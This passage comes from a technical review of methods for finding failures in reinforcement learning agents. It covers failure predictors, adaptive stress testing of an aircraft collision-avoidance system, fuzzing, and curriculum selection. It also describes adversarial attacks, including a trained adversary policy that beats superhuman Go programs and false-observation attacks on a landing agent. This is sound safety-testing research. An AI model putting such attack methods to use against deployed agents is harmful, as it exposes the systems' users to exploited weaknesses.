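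Bartlett and colleagues also report that INDAGO-Nexus took 18% to 67% less time than INDAGO to find its first failure. However, INDAGO's times barely varied over 50 runs. In parking, the middle half of them lay within 0.03 of each other, around a median of 150.5. This suggests that INDAGO's times mostly reflect a fixed amount of time allotted to each search. If so, the comparison is a weaker measure of how quickly each tool finds a failure.

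### Predicting the whole episode

The predictors so far go directly from a scenario to a risk, without using what happens in between. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied the towel robot, also use the rest of the training log. Their predictor, DreamTest, is a world model, a learned substitute for the simulator that predicts what follows from each action. They train it on the observation, action and reward at every step.

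DreamTest starts from the settings of an untried scenario. At each step it predicts the agent's next action, the situation that follows, the chance that the episode ends there and the chance that such an ending would be a failure. It runs neither the simulator nor the agent, whose behaviour it has learned to copy from the log. It repeats the process K times with some randomness, and the risk score is

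$$s(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t}\left[\hat{d}_{k,t}\prod_{u<t}\left(1-\hat{d}_{k,u}\right)\right]\hat{y}_{k,t}$$

where d̂ is the predicted chance that the episode ends at a step, given that it has lasted until then, and ŷ is the predicted chance of failure. The part in square brackets is the chance that the episode gets as far as step t and ends there.

Suppose an imagined episode has at most three steps. It has a 0.1 chance of ending at the first step and, if it continues, a 0.5 chance of ending at the second. The weights are then 0.1, 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the remaining 0.45. If the predicted chances of failure are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the score is 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.56. The weights are necessary because the model learned to recognise failure only from the last steps of recorded episodes, so its failure prediction for a step means little unless the episode could end there.

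The imagined episodes are only roughly accurate. In the driving task, which uses camera images, the model accounts for 64% of the variation in the agent's actions, and errors in the predicted situation grow with every step. The imagined episodes are still accurate enough to help rank scenarios.

Xu and colleagues tested DreamTest on the same three tasks as INDAGO. They ran the 50 scenarios each method proposed and counted the novel failures. The table compares DreamTest with the best alternative predictor, each paired with the search procedure that worked best for it. Each predictor is an average of ten separately trained models.

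| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best rival predictor | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| p-value of the difference | 0.019 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The difference for the humanoid could be due to chance. INDAGO's classifier was the best competing method in parking and for the humanoid. INDAGO-Nexus found 5.7 novel failures in parking, compared with 0.5 for random testing. The researchers could run INDAGO-Nexus only in parking.

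The best search procedure differed between tasks, and a tester would not know in advance which to use. Hill climbing worked best with DreamTest in parking. In driving, the best procedure was to score 3,000 random scenarios and run the top 50, which is close to Uesato and colleagues' original method. For the humanoid, all three procedures did about equally well. DreamTest also lost at least one direct comparison with INDAGO's classifier, finding 10.1 novel failures to the classifier's 11.2 when both used the genetic algorithm in parking.

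### Outdated labels

The training log records how the agent did during training, but the finished agent may do better or worse. Earlier evaluations of failure predictors treated these old outcomes as correct. Xu and colleagues checked them by rerunning most of the recorded scenarios with the finished agent. The last two columns of the table are estimates from their figures.

| Task | Scenarios rerun | Failures that now passed | Passes that now failed | Share of old failures that failed again | Share of old passes that now failed |
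|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 40% | 0.5% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 40% | 4% |
| Driving | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 60% | 6% |

In parking, only 2% of the labels changed, but these included about 60% of the recorded failures. The overall failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. The log recorded passes for about three in ten of the scenarios that the finished agent failed. An evaluation based on the log would therefore count many correct predictions as wrong, and vice versa.

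Both learning and chance probably contributed to the changes. During training, an agent may fail because of a random exploratory action that the finished agent would not take. The humanoid and driving simulators also give different results from run to run, and each new label comes from a single run. For the humanoid, the changes in the two directions nearly cancel out, as they would if chance caused many of them.

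The same figures support the assumption that early and late agents fail in related ways. In the humanoid and driving tasks, the finished agent was roughly ten times as likely to fail a scenario it had failed during training as one it had passed. In parking, it was nearly 90 times as likely. The training log is therefore useful for predicting where the finished agent may fail, though it is a poor record of what that agent can do.

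A tester can measure a predictor's accuracy more reliably by first rerunning the held-out scenarios with the finished agent. Biagiola and Tonella calculated INDAGO's precision and recall from the recorded outcomes, so those figures are less reliable than its failure counts, which they got by running the finished agent.

### Finding the same failures again

A search that starts from known failures may return those same failures. In driving, the genetic algorithm with DreamTest proposed 50 scenarios, of which 36.8 failed on average. But 33.0 of these were exact copies of failures in the training log, so only 3.8 were novel. Scoring random scenarios produced 12.2 novel failures. A tester who counted every failure would choose the genetic algorithm, although it found less than a third as many novel ones.

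Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest's accuracy may have caused this. If DreamTest correctly gives a very high risk to a known failure and the scenarios around it, nothing pushes the search away from them. A less accurate predictor gives more erratic scores, which can push the search elsewhere. The 42 driving failures that Biagiola and Tonella found with a genetic algorithm may also include repeats, since that search also started from old failures and they counted every failure it found.

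Removing exact copies is a minimal test of novelty. Xu and colleagues treat two scenarios as the same only if every setting matches after rounding to four decimal places. If one joint of the humanoid starts at 0.0102 radians instead of 0.0100, the scenario counts as new, even if the robot falls in the same way.

Xu and colleagues therefore also grouped the failures by what happened during the episode. Biagiola and Tonella had used a formula to choose the number of clusters, but a different number can change which method appears to find more variety. Xu and colleagues therefore counted the clusters each method covered for every number of clusters from 2 to 40. DreamTest usually covered the most. The main exception was driving, where several other methods covered more clusters when they divided the failures into only a few.

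Different clusters do not necessarily correspond to different faults. In all three studies, the researchers added zeros to the end of shorter episodes to make all episodes the same length. For driving, Xu and colleagues recorded the car's distance from the middle of the road, so the added zeros look the same as perfect driving. Two cars that leave the road in the same way at different times could therefore end up in different clusters. A tester should watch a few episodes from each cluster before reporting the number of distinct problems.

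### How often the best predictor is wrong

Even DreamTest raises many false alarms. Xu and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. For a predictor that ranks scenarios at random, this area equals the failure rate. The table gives the results for the updated labels.

| Task | Random ranking | Best rival | DreamTest |
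|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1.4% | 6.1% | 12.0% |
| Humanoid | 6.6% | 17.7% | 19.8% |
| Driving | 12.8% | 30.4% | 42.2% |

An average precision of 12% means, roughly speaking, that seven of every eight parking scenarios flagged as failures would pass. This is still more than eight times better than random ranking. Of the 50 scenarios that the best searches proposed, 24% to 43% were novel failures. A predicted failure is therefore unconfirmed until the tester runs the scenario, and a low score doesn't prove that a scenario is safe.

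A tester can't treat the model's scores as failure probabilities or average them to get a failure rate, because Xu and colleagues showed the model extra failures during training, which can inflate its scores. Uesato and colleagues estimated failure rates by using their predictor to choose risky scenarios, running the agent on them, and correcting the estimate for that selection.

To test how much imagining the episode contributes, Xu and colleagues skipped that step and predicted the outcome directly from what the world model had learned about each scenario. Measured against the old labels, average precision fell from 39.3% to 17.7% in driving and from 15.6% to 12.1% in parking, but hardly changed for the humanoid (21.0% and 20.5%). The humanoid's scenario is its starting posture and movement, which may largely determine whether it falls, while the outcome in driving depends much more on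 what the car does during the episode.

A predictor saves time only if running the agent is slow. Training one DreamTest model for parking takes about 20 minutes, so training ten in a row takes over three hours, and the search takes up to another hour. At a rate of 0.5 novel failures per 50 runs, random testing would need about 1,450 runs to find 14.5 novel failures. At one second per run, that would take 24 minutes. At 30 seconds per run, it would take 12 hours, and the predictor would save most of that time.

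Without a usable training log, a tester can rank scenarios by how difficult the task appears, as Lin and colleagues do. They also spread their tests widely, because an agent may pass a difficult scenario and fail an easier one.

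## Adversarial testing and stress testing

The methods so far start from a record of what the agent has done. A tester can also look for failures directly by using an adversary, which is a search procedure or a second agent that tries to make the tested agent fail. The adversary may choose the starting scenario, the chance events during an episode, or the moves of an opponent.

An overview by Stanford AI Lab separates three aims of such testing: finding any failure at all (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz, Anthony Corso and colleagues, also treats falsification and the estimation of failure probability as separate problems. Falsification can be too easy to be useful. Corso told Stanford HAI that for a car in a city "you can always find some pathological situation" that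 ends in a crash. If an oncoming car swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment, for example, no driver could avoid it, so testers learn nothing about the agent from the crash.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. In the version by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, a reinforcement learning agent acts as the adversary. At every step it chooses a disturbance, meaning any chance event in the environment, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next movement. It looks for the sequence of disturbances that solves

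$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

where x_t is the disturbance at step t, s_t is the state of the simulator, p is the probability density of that disturbance in that state, and E is the set of failure states. The tester has to supply p, from data or expert knowledge.

Suppose a spacecraft is landing in gusty wind. The gusts are independent and follow a normal distribution, and we measure them in standard deviations. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of a sequence is then

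$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_t x_t^2$$

Take two five-step sequences that both end in a crash. In one, every gust has a strength of 2, so the log-likelihood is −½ × 5 × 4 = −10. In the other, four steps are calm and one gust has a strength of 5, which gives −½ × 25 = −12.5. The steady wind is therefore e^2.5, or about 12, times likelier than the single violent gust, and the search should report it. (We can drop the constant because both sequences have the same number of steps.)

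Lee and colleagues turn this objective into a reward for the adversary:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the episode ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here R_E is a fixed reward for causing a failure, and d is the miss distance, which measures how close the episode came to failure. The miss distance lets the adversary distinguish a near miss from an uneventful landing before it has found any failures.

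The scale of these rewards affects whether the adversary learns to cause failures. Suppose R_E is 0, a calm descent that misses a crash by 3 metres earns −3, and a steady wind that causes a crash earns −10. The adversary then earns more by not causing a failure. If the tester multiplies the miss distance by 100, the calm descent earns −300 and the crash becomes the better result. The reward also ignores severity, so a scrape counts as much as a fatal crash. Once the adversary can cause a failure, it can increase its reward only by finding likelier ones.

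This method needs little access to the tested system. If the simulator does not expose its state, the adversary can choose the random seed at each step instead of the disturbance. To return to an earlier moment, it restarts the episode and replays the same seeds. The simulator only has to output the likelihood of each step, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance.

Lee and colleagues choose the seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the sequences tried so far. At each point in the tree, it usually picks the seed with the highest value of

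$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

where Q(s, x) is the average total reward after choosing seed x at point s, N(s) is the number of visits to that point, N(s, x) is the number of times the search chose x there, and c sets the amount of exploration. Suppose c is 100 and the search has visited a point 100 times. A seed it tried 50 times, with an average of −120, scores about −90. A seed it tried only 5 times, with an average of −180, scores about −84, so the search tries that one next.

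### The aircraft study

Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The prototype was a compiled program whose internal state they could not read. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary controlled the random part of the pilots' flying. The simulated pilots always obeyed a first warning after a five-second delay.

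The researchers searched for near collisions in 100 starting encounters, simulating 2,000 flights for each, and found them in 18 encounters. In several cases, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so a pilot told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. The researchers could not tell whether a near collision was impossible in the other 82 encounters or the search had missed one.

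In some of the failures, a pilot flew in the opposite direction to the warning before obeying it, which pilots do not normally do. The simulation assumed that pilots keep flying as they had intended during the delay, so it treated such a manoeuvre as no less likely after a warning than before. The failures are therefore "most likely" only according to the tester's model of disturbances.

The likelihood also leaves out how rare the starting encounter is, because the search holds the start fixed. The paper calls one near collision operationally very unlikely, since one aircraft was turning fast while the other was descending fast, but its probability density was about 12 times that of the altitude-crossing example. These densities alone are therefore a poor basis for ranking failures from different starts.

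### What the most likely failure leaves out

*Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) describes the result of adaptive stress testing as the mode, or highest point, of the distribution of failures. The mode may not belong to the most common kind of failure. Suppose an agent can fail in one way along a single path with probability 0.001, and in another way along 50 paths with probability 0.0004 each. The single path is the most likely, but the second kind of failure has a total probability of 0.02, so it occurs 20 times as often.

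*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) notes that searches of this type also tend to converge on one kind of failure. In the aircraft study, Lee and colleagues found varied failures by searching from many different starting points. A tester with only one starting point could exclude each failure after finding it and search again, but would need a rule for deciding when two failures are the same.

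Later work has made the search faster. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose the disturbances, and found more likely failures with less computation. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026) updates only part of a trajectory at each iteration instead of simulating each one from the beginning. It performed better than alternative approaches in tests of a car with a neural-network controller.

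Lee and colleagues also offer a version that compares an old system with a new one. It runs both in parallel with the same random seeds and rewards the adversary when only the new one fails. A tester could use it on a retrained agent to look for failures that the retraining introduced, which replaying the old agent's failures would not reveal.

### Fuzzing and evolutionary search

Fuzzing is a software testing technique that runs a program on many slightly altered inputs and keeps the promising ones to alter further. MDPFuzz, which Pang, Yuan and Wang introduced in 2022, applies it to agents that make sequences of decisions. It keeps a pool of starting scenarios and more often selects those where a small change greatly affects the reward. It then changes the selected scenario, runs the agent on the new version, and adds that version to the pool if the agent's reward fell or the agent passed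 through an unfamiliar sequence of states.

MDPFuzz judges familiarity using a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the states visited so far as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. A sequence with a low probability under this model counts as new. This is called coverage guidance because it is meant to push the search into parts of the task not yet covered.

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues tested that idea in a replicability study in 2024. They reimplemented MDPFuzz, ran it on the four original tasks and three new ones, and compared it with random testing and with a version that lacked the mixture model. They also tried different parameter settings. In most cases the version without coverage guidance found more failures, and the study concluded that the guidance does not help to find more faults. (Lin and colleagues cite the study as confirming that the guidance is effective but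 slow, which is close to the opposite of its conclusion about effectiveness.)

Coverage guidance can also take a lot of computing time. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with a walking humanoid, MDPFuzz took about 553 seconds to analyse one test. Preparing its initial pool of 2,000 scenarios would have taken more than 12 days, so they switched off coverage guidance for the humanoid.

STARLA, a method by Zolfagharian and colleagues, uses a genetic algorithm to recombine and alter earlier episodes. It groups situations in which the agent's action values are nearly the same. For example, if the groups are 5 points wide, a situation with action values of 12 and 8 falls into the same group as one with values of 13 and 9. STARLA represents each episode as a list of ones and zeros showing which groups occurred in it. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, uses this list to estimate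 how likely the episode is to contain a failure, and the genetic algorithm favours episodes with high estimates.

This gives the search a signal even when all successful episodes earn the same reward. But STARLA needs the agent's action values and a set of episodes labelled as passes or failures, so it depends on the record almost as much as a failure predictor does. Like the value signals, it can't distinguish a dangerous situation from a safe one if the agent gives both the same action values, because it puts them in the same group.

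### Why reward stops guiding the search

A search guided by reward relies on lower-reward scenarios being closer to failure. This is often true for a poor agent, whose rewards vary widely. As the agent improves, more scenarios earn close to the maximum reward, and the remaining differences may have little to do with safety. Lin and colleagues' tests of four agents show how much the link between reward and failure depends on the task.

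In Cart Pole, all successful episodes earn the same reward, so reward can't guide a search towards failures. In Lunar Lander, reward is misleading because some starts near the middle of the range earn low rewards even though the agent succeeds, while the failures lie towards one corner. For the humanoid, high-reward scenarios surround some of the failures, so a search that moves towards lower rewards is likely to miss them. Mountain Car is the only one of the four environments where rewards fall steadily towards the region of failures.

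The tester can replace reward with a miss distance, which measures how close the agent came to meeting the failure condition. For Cart Pole, the tester could record the largest angle the pole reached. A run in which the pole leaned 11 degrees would then rank as more dangerous than one in which it never leaned more than 2 degrees, although both earn 500 points. But a miss distance can mislead the search if the agent handles a near miss reliably and fails somewhere else without warning.

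### Prior Random Testing

Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing scenarios without using reward or any other test result. Their method, Prior Random Testing, spreads scenarios evenly over the allowed settings but starts with those that the task itself makes hard. Someone who knows the task has to identify these settings. In Cart Pole they are the extreme positions and speeds, because the agent has to bring the cart and pole back to the centre. In Mountain Car the hardest start is in the middle of the range, near the bottom of the valley with no speed.

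The method places each new test as far as possible from the nearest earlier one. Suppose a setting runs from 0 to 1 and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next value is 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest tested value, followed by 0.5, which is 0.2 from the nearest. Because this rule favours the ends of the range, the researchers swapped the middle of each range with its ends for Mountain Car so that the method would begin in the middle.

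With several settings, finding the point farthest from all earlier tests takes too much computation, so the method fixes one setting at a time. It starts with the setting that has the largest gap, keeps only the earlier tests with similar values for that setting, and then looks for the largest gap in the next setting.

The table gives the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. CureFuzz is another fuzzer, guided by curiosity about new states. QD is an evolutionary search for varied behaviour, and G-Model trains a generative model to propose scenarios.

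| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

Prior Random Testing needed less than half as many tests as random testing on every task. For the humanoid, Prior Random Testing's advantage over CureFuzz and QD could be due to chance (p = 0.21 and 0.17). MDPFuzz was much better on Mountain Car, partly because the researchers had expected failures in the middle, but they lay some distance from it.

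The 96 tests for MDPFuzz exclude the 2,000 passing runs the researchers used to prepare it. Counting those runs, MDPFuzz needed about as many as random testing. At this agent's failure rate, 2,000 random runs have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one failure, so the preparation alone would often have found one.

The comparison also gives Prior Random Testing an information advantage, because it was the only method given a person's judgement of which starts are hard. The number of tests before the first failure favours methods that go straight to the obvious hard cases, and it does not measure how many different failures a method would find with more tests. Once QD has found one failure, it finds many more by concentrating on altering that scenario. But it missed a group of Cart Pole failures in which the cart starts stationary at the far left.

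### Block-shaped and point-shaped failures

Lin and colleagues then used their method to map the failures of agents trained with eight different algorithms on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, running up to 100,000 tests on each. Many failures formed blocks, or continuous regions of similar scenarios. These usually lay where the task was hard, and agents trained with different algorithms on the same task failed in similar regions. A tester can therefore use earlier agents' failures to decide where to test a new agent.

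Other failures were isolated points, often in parts of the range that did not look difficult. Only an even spread of tests can find these without further information, and how well it does so depends on the number of settings. If N tests cover M settings evenly, the spacing between neighbouring tests is roughly

$$N^{-1/M}$$

as a share of each setting's range. With 10,000 tests, the spacing is 1% for the two settings of Mountain Car and 10% for the four settings of Cart Pole. A block that covers a fifth of every range is hard to miss in either task, but an isolated failure in Cart Pole could easily fall between the tests. For the 47 settings of the humanoid, the spacing is 82%, and no affordable number of tests would cover the range. This is why the researchers did not map the humanoid's failures.

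The method needs almost no access to the agent, only the allowed range of each setting and a pass condition. It changes nothing after the episode begins, so it can't find failures caused by a gust of wind or a sensor error during the episode.

### Running several kinds of test

To compare these methods, a tester has to connect each one to the simulator. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that does this for many common simulators, with one or several agents. The tool wraps two functions that most reinforcement learning simulators have, one that starts an episode and one that carries out each step. The tester's code can then set the scenario at the start of an episode and change what the agent observes at each step. The tool can also log every interaction, so the same set-up can serve for direct search and for building the agent's record. Mazouni and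 colleagues used it in their replication of MDPFuzz.

Gross and colleagues use "adversarial testing" more narrowly, for tests that give the agent false observations. In their example, a spacecraft's altitude reading is slightly too high, so the agent fires its engines too late. They treat random sensor noise as a special case of such an attack. However, an adversary that chooses each error can find failures that random noise would almost never produce, so passing a test with random noise does not show that the agent would withstand deliberate interference.

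The tool also supports metamorphic testing, which checks whether a change in the scenario has the expected effect on the result. For example, an agent that lands safely in strong wind should also land in light wind. If it crashes in light wind, the tester has found a weakness that a search for difficult conditions would have missed.

### Opponents trained to win: the case of Go

If an agent normally plays against an opponent, the tester can train an opponent to beat that agent. The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory. KataGo, an open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and is stronger than the best human players.

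*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, and was rewarded for beating this one opponent. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

The adversary was not good at Go, and human amateurs could beat it. An early version had won through a technicality in the scoring rules, which led some people to doubt that the weakness was real. A later version won by capturing stones. It steered the game towards positions in which a large group of KataGo's stones formed a ring, and KataGo treated the group as safe until it was too late to save it. The strategy also worked against other strong Go programs without further training. Human experts could learn it and use it to beat superhuman programs consistently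 without help from a computer.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others. One alternated, over several rounds, between training a new adversary against the program and training the program against that adversary. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

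Some of the defences protected the program against known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring-shaped pattern, so the programs had learned to handle particular examples but not to judge the pattern in general. By the end of that study, no one had shown a defence in Go that held up against an adversary trained specifically to beat it.

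KataGo's own game records were unlikely to reveal this weakness. In self-play, both sides have the same weakness, so neither tends to steer toward such a position or exploit it. Signals computed from those records would probably not have helped either. KataGo's value estimate stayed high until shortly before it lost the stones, so a search for low estimates would not have flagged the position in time. A novelty score can identify an unfamiliar position only after it has occurred, and a temporal-difference error appears only when the value estimate drops. The adversary was useful because it produced games that almost never occur in ordinary play.

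Not every failure found by adversarial testing is important. Go players may copy a winning strategy, so a weakness that was rare in ordinary play can become common once people know about it. But a warehouse cart has no opponent looking for its weaknesses. If a failure occurs only when a dozen boxes slide into specific positions, a tester might reasonably give it a lower priority than a less dramatic failure that occurs every month.

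### Comparing the two approaches

The record shows where an agent had difficulty under the conditions it met, while direct search can also test conditions outside the record. The methods need different kinds of access, so the access available may determine the choice regardless of their other differences.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
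| Search of the agent's record | Saved steps, action probabilities and value estimates; a simulator that can restore a situation | Difficulties the agent has already met | Situations absent from the record; confident mistakes |
| Adaptive stress testing | Control of disturbances or random seeds, and a model of how likely they are | Likely chains of events that end in failure | Other kinds of failure from the same start |
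| MDPFuzz | Control of the starting scenario; states and rewards | Failures surrounded by low rewards | Failures where rewards are uniform or misleading |
| STARLA | Action values and labelled episodes | Failures that resemble recorded ones | Situations that the agent values wrongly |
| Prior Random Testing | The range of each setting and a judgement of what is hard | Blocks of failures in hard regions | Isolated failures, especially with many settings |
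| Trained opponent | A task with an opponent, and a very large number of episodes against the agent | Weaknesses that someone could exploit | Failures that no opponent's moves can cause |

An outside tester who receives only a compiled program, as Lee and colleagues did, can't search a record of value estimates but can still control the random seeds. A company that has recorded a robot in a real warehouse and has no good simulator may be able to use only that record.

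A recorded failure has occurred at least once, so the tester knows that the agent can reach it. A failure found by direct search may depend on an unrealistic model of disturbances, as with the pilots who flew against their warnings, and the tester has to check that it could happen and that some policy could avoid it. But direct search returns episodes that failed, whereas something flagged in the record may turn out to be harmless.

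Neither approach proves that an agent is safe when it finds no failures. How sure a tester can be of a system after such a search is an open question, according to Stanford AI Lab. Random testing at least gives an upper limit on the failure rate, because the tester knows how the scenarios were drawn. Twenty thousand adversarial episodes without a failure give no such limit, because the adversary may have searched only one safe part of the task.

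The two approaches can also be used together. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) combines adaptive stress testing with critical states that experts identify. A tester could use flagged moments from the record, or boundary states, in the same way and let the adversary choose disturbances from there. If a 200-step episode has a flagged moment at step 150, starting at step 140 leaves 60 steps to search instead of 200. The resulting likelihood covers only those 60 steps, so the tester also has to find out how often the agent reaches step 140 in that state.

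## Training the agent on the scenarios it fails

Once the tester has a set of scenarios that the agent fails but another policy can pass, the agent can train on them. The tester has to decide which scenarios to include, how often to use each, what ordinary material to mix in and when to stop. Training on all the failures until they disappear can go wrong, because some scenarios may be too hard to teach the agent anything and the training may damage skills it already has.

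### Scoring scenarios by surprise

Much of the research on choosing scenarios comes from unsupervised environment design, in which a program selects an agent's training scenarios as the agent learns. One widely used method, Prioritised Level Replay (PLR, 2021), generates random scenarios and scores each one after running the agent on it. It stores the high-scoring scenarios and returns to them based on their scores and the time since the last visit. *Towards Agent-based Test Support Systems* (2025) describes a version in which priority depends on 1/rank, so four stored scenarios would have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. If nothing else affected the choice, the agent would train on the top scenario 48% of the time and on the bottom one 12%.

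ACCEL (2022) adds an editing step that makes small random changes to high-scoring scenarios and stores the useful results, on the assumption that a slightly altered scenario will have a similar score.

The ideal score for both methods is regret, the difference between the best possible total reward in a scenario and the agent's own. Since the best possible reward is usually unknown, they commonly substitute a measure of how far the agent's value estimates were wrong. One such measure, positive value loss (PVL), starts by adding up the temporal-difference errors δ from each step t to the end of the episode:

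$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later errors. PVL is the average of A_t over the episode, with negative values counted as zero, so it is high when an episode goes better than the agent estimated. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) averages R_max − V(s) over the episode, where R_max is the highest total reward the agent has earned in that scenario. *TRACED* (2025) reports that researchers have also used policy entropy and the one-step temporal-difference error as scores. A tester may already have both in the agent's record.

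These scores can favour scenarios the agent has already mastered. Suppose passing earns 1 point at the end of the episode and failing earns 0, with no discounting and λ = 1. The agent can't tell the scenarios apart, so its value estimate is 0.5 throughout. PVL is then 0.5 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The table gives the average scores and, in its last column, an alternative that uses only the success rate p.

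| Success rate p | PVL | MaxMC | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In this example, PVL is highest for the scenario the agent always passes. This happens because the value estimate is inaccurate. If it equalled the true success rate p throughout each episode, the average PVL would be p(1 − p).

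Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found a similar problem in JaxNav, a simulated task in which a robot steers around obstacles using laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 scenarios with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 and compared the scores. MaxMC did not correlate with p(1 − p) and correlated only slightly with the success rate. PVL correlated weakly with p(1 − p), but it varied so much that many mastered scenarios also received high scores. The researchers suspect the cause is poor value estimates, because the robot observes only part of its surroundings.

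### Scoring by success rate

Rutherford and colleagues therefore select scenarios directly by learnability,

$$L = p(1-p)$$

If p is the agent's pass rate, p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the agent passes half the time and 0 when it always passes or always fails. Here p can be read as the chance that an episode shows the agent a success, and 1 − p as the room left for improvement. If the agent is rewarded only for passing and every attempt fails, all the attempts earn the same reward, so the agent has no evidence that one choice was better than another.

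With its default settings, Sampling for Learnability runs the current agent on 5,000 random scenarios and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent then trains for 50 rounds, with half of each batch from this set and half from new random scenarios, before the method selects a new set. In single-robot JaxNav, all the methods tested had similar average success, but agents trained on high-learnability scenarios did better on their own worst scenarios. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopted the learnability score because of these findings.

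A tester who has already checked that every scenario is solvable can instead rank scenarios by 1 − p, which puts the hardest first. Rutherford and colleagues found that this ranking worked as well as learnability when every scenario was solvable, but did badly with unrestricted scenarios because it selected impossible ones. So a scenario that the agent always fails may still be useful in training. The agent may first learn something from other scenarios that lets it occasionally pass this one.

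Learnability also has practical drawbacks. Estimating p takes repeated runs, and an agent that passes a scenario 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten runs in a row, which gives a score of zero. Learnability can also be high when the outcome depends on chance. The agent that bets correctly on a 60:40 outcome has a learnability of 0.24, close to the maximum, although it has nothing left to learn. Rutherford and colleagues limit the method to tasks without random outcomes, where each episode either passes or fails. Regret has a related weakness, according to *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025). Randomness or hidden information can leave some regret that no training will remove, and selecting scenarios by regret will then keep returning the same ones.

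A newer score, from *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026), needs fewer runs. It is high for episodes in which the agent was in a promising position and then lost it. Suppose the agent's value estimates over three steps are 5, 8 and 0, with no rewards. The difference between the best estimate and the final outcome is 8, so the scenario scores highly. PVL with γ = λ = 1 would be zero, because from every step the episode ended worse than estimated. The full method averages such differences over several time spans, and it outperformed the older value-based scores in the paper's experiments. Because a value estimate can be too high in an impossible scenario, the method sets the score to zero for any scenario the agent has never passed. A tester with a successful reference run can skip this rule, which would otherwise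 remove some of the most serious failures.

### Comparing the selection methods

No single selection method performs best in every case. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. The table gives two of the robots' success rates on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty and on structured terrain, such as stairs and trenches, that no method had used in training.

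| Training terrain | Go1, random | Go1, new types | Barkour, random | Barkour, new types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full range of difficulty | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Random, easy only | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Random, mixed difficulty | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Step up or down by success | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| PLR with positive value loss | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
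| PLR with learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| ACCEL with positive value loss | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |

Under the step-up rule, each terrain has 11 levels of difficulty, and 32 copies of the robot try it together. The terrain gets harder when at least half of them succeed, and easier when they cover less than half the commanded distance on average. This method was among the best in 13 of 20 comparisons, more often than any other, although it needs neither a value-based score nor a store of old scenarios. When Gilewicz and colleagues chose scenarios by learnability in a version of ACCEL, success on random terrain rose from 51.1% to 59.9% for the Barkour robot, but fell from 91.2% to 83.8% for another robot, W01-TEK.

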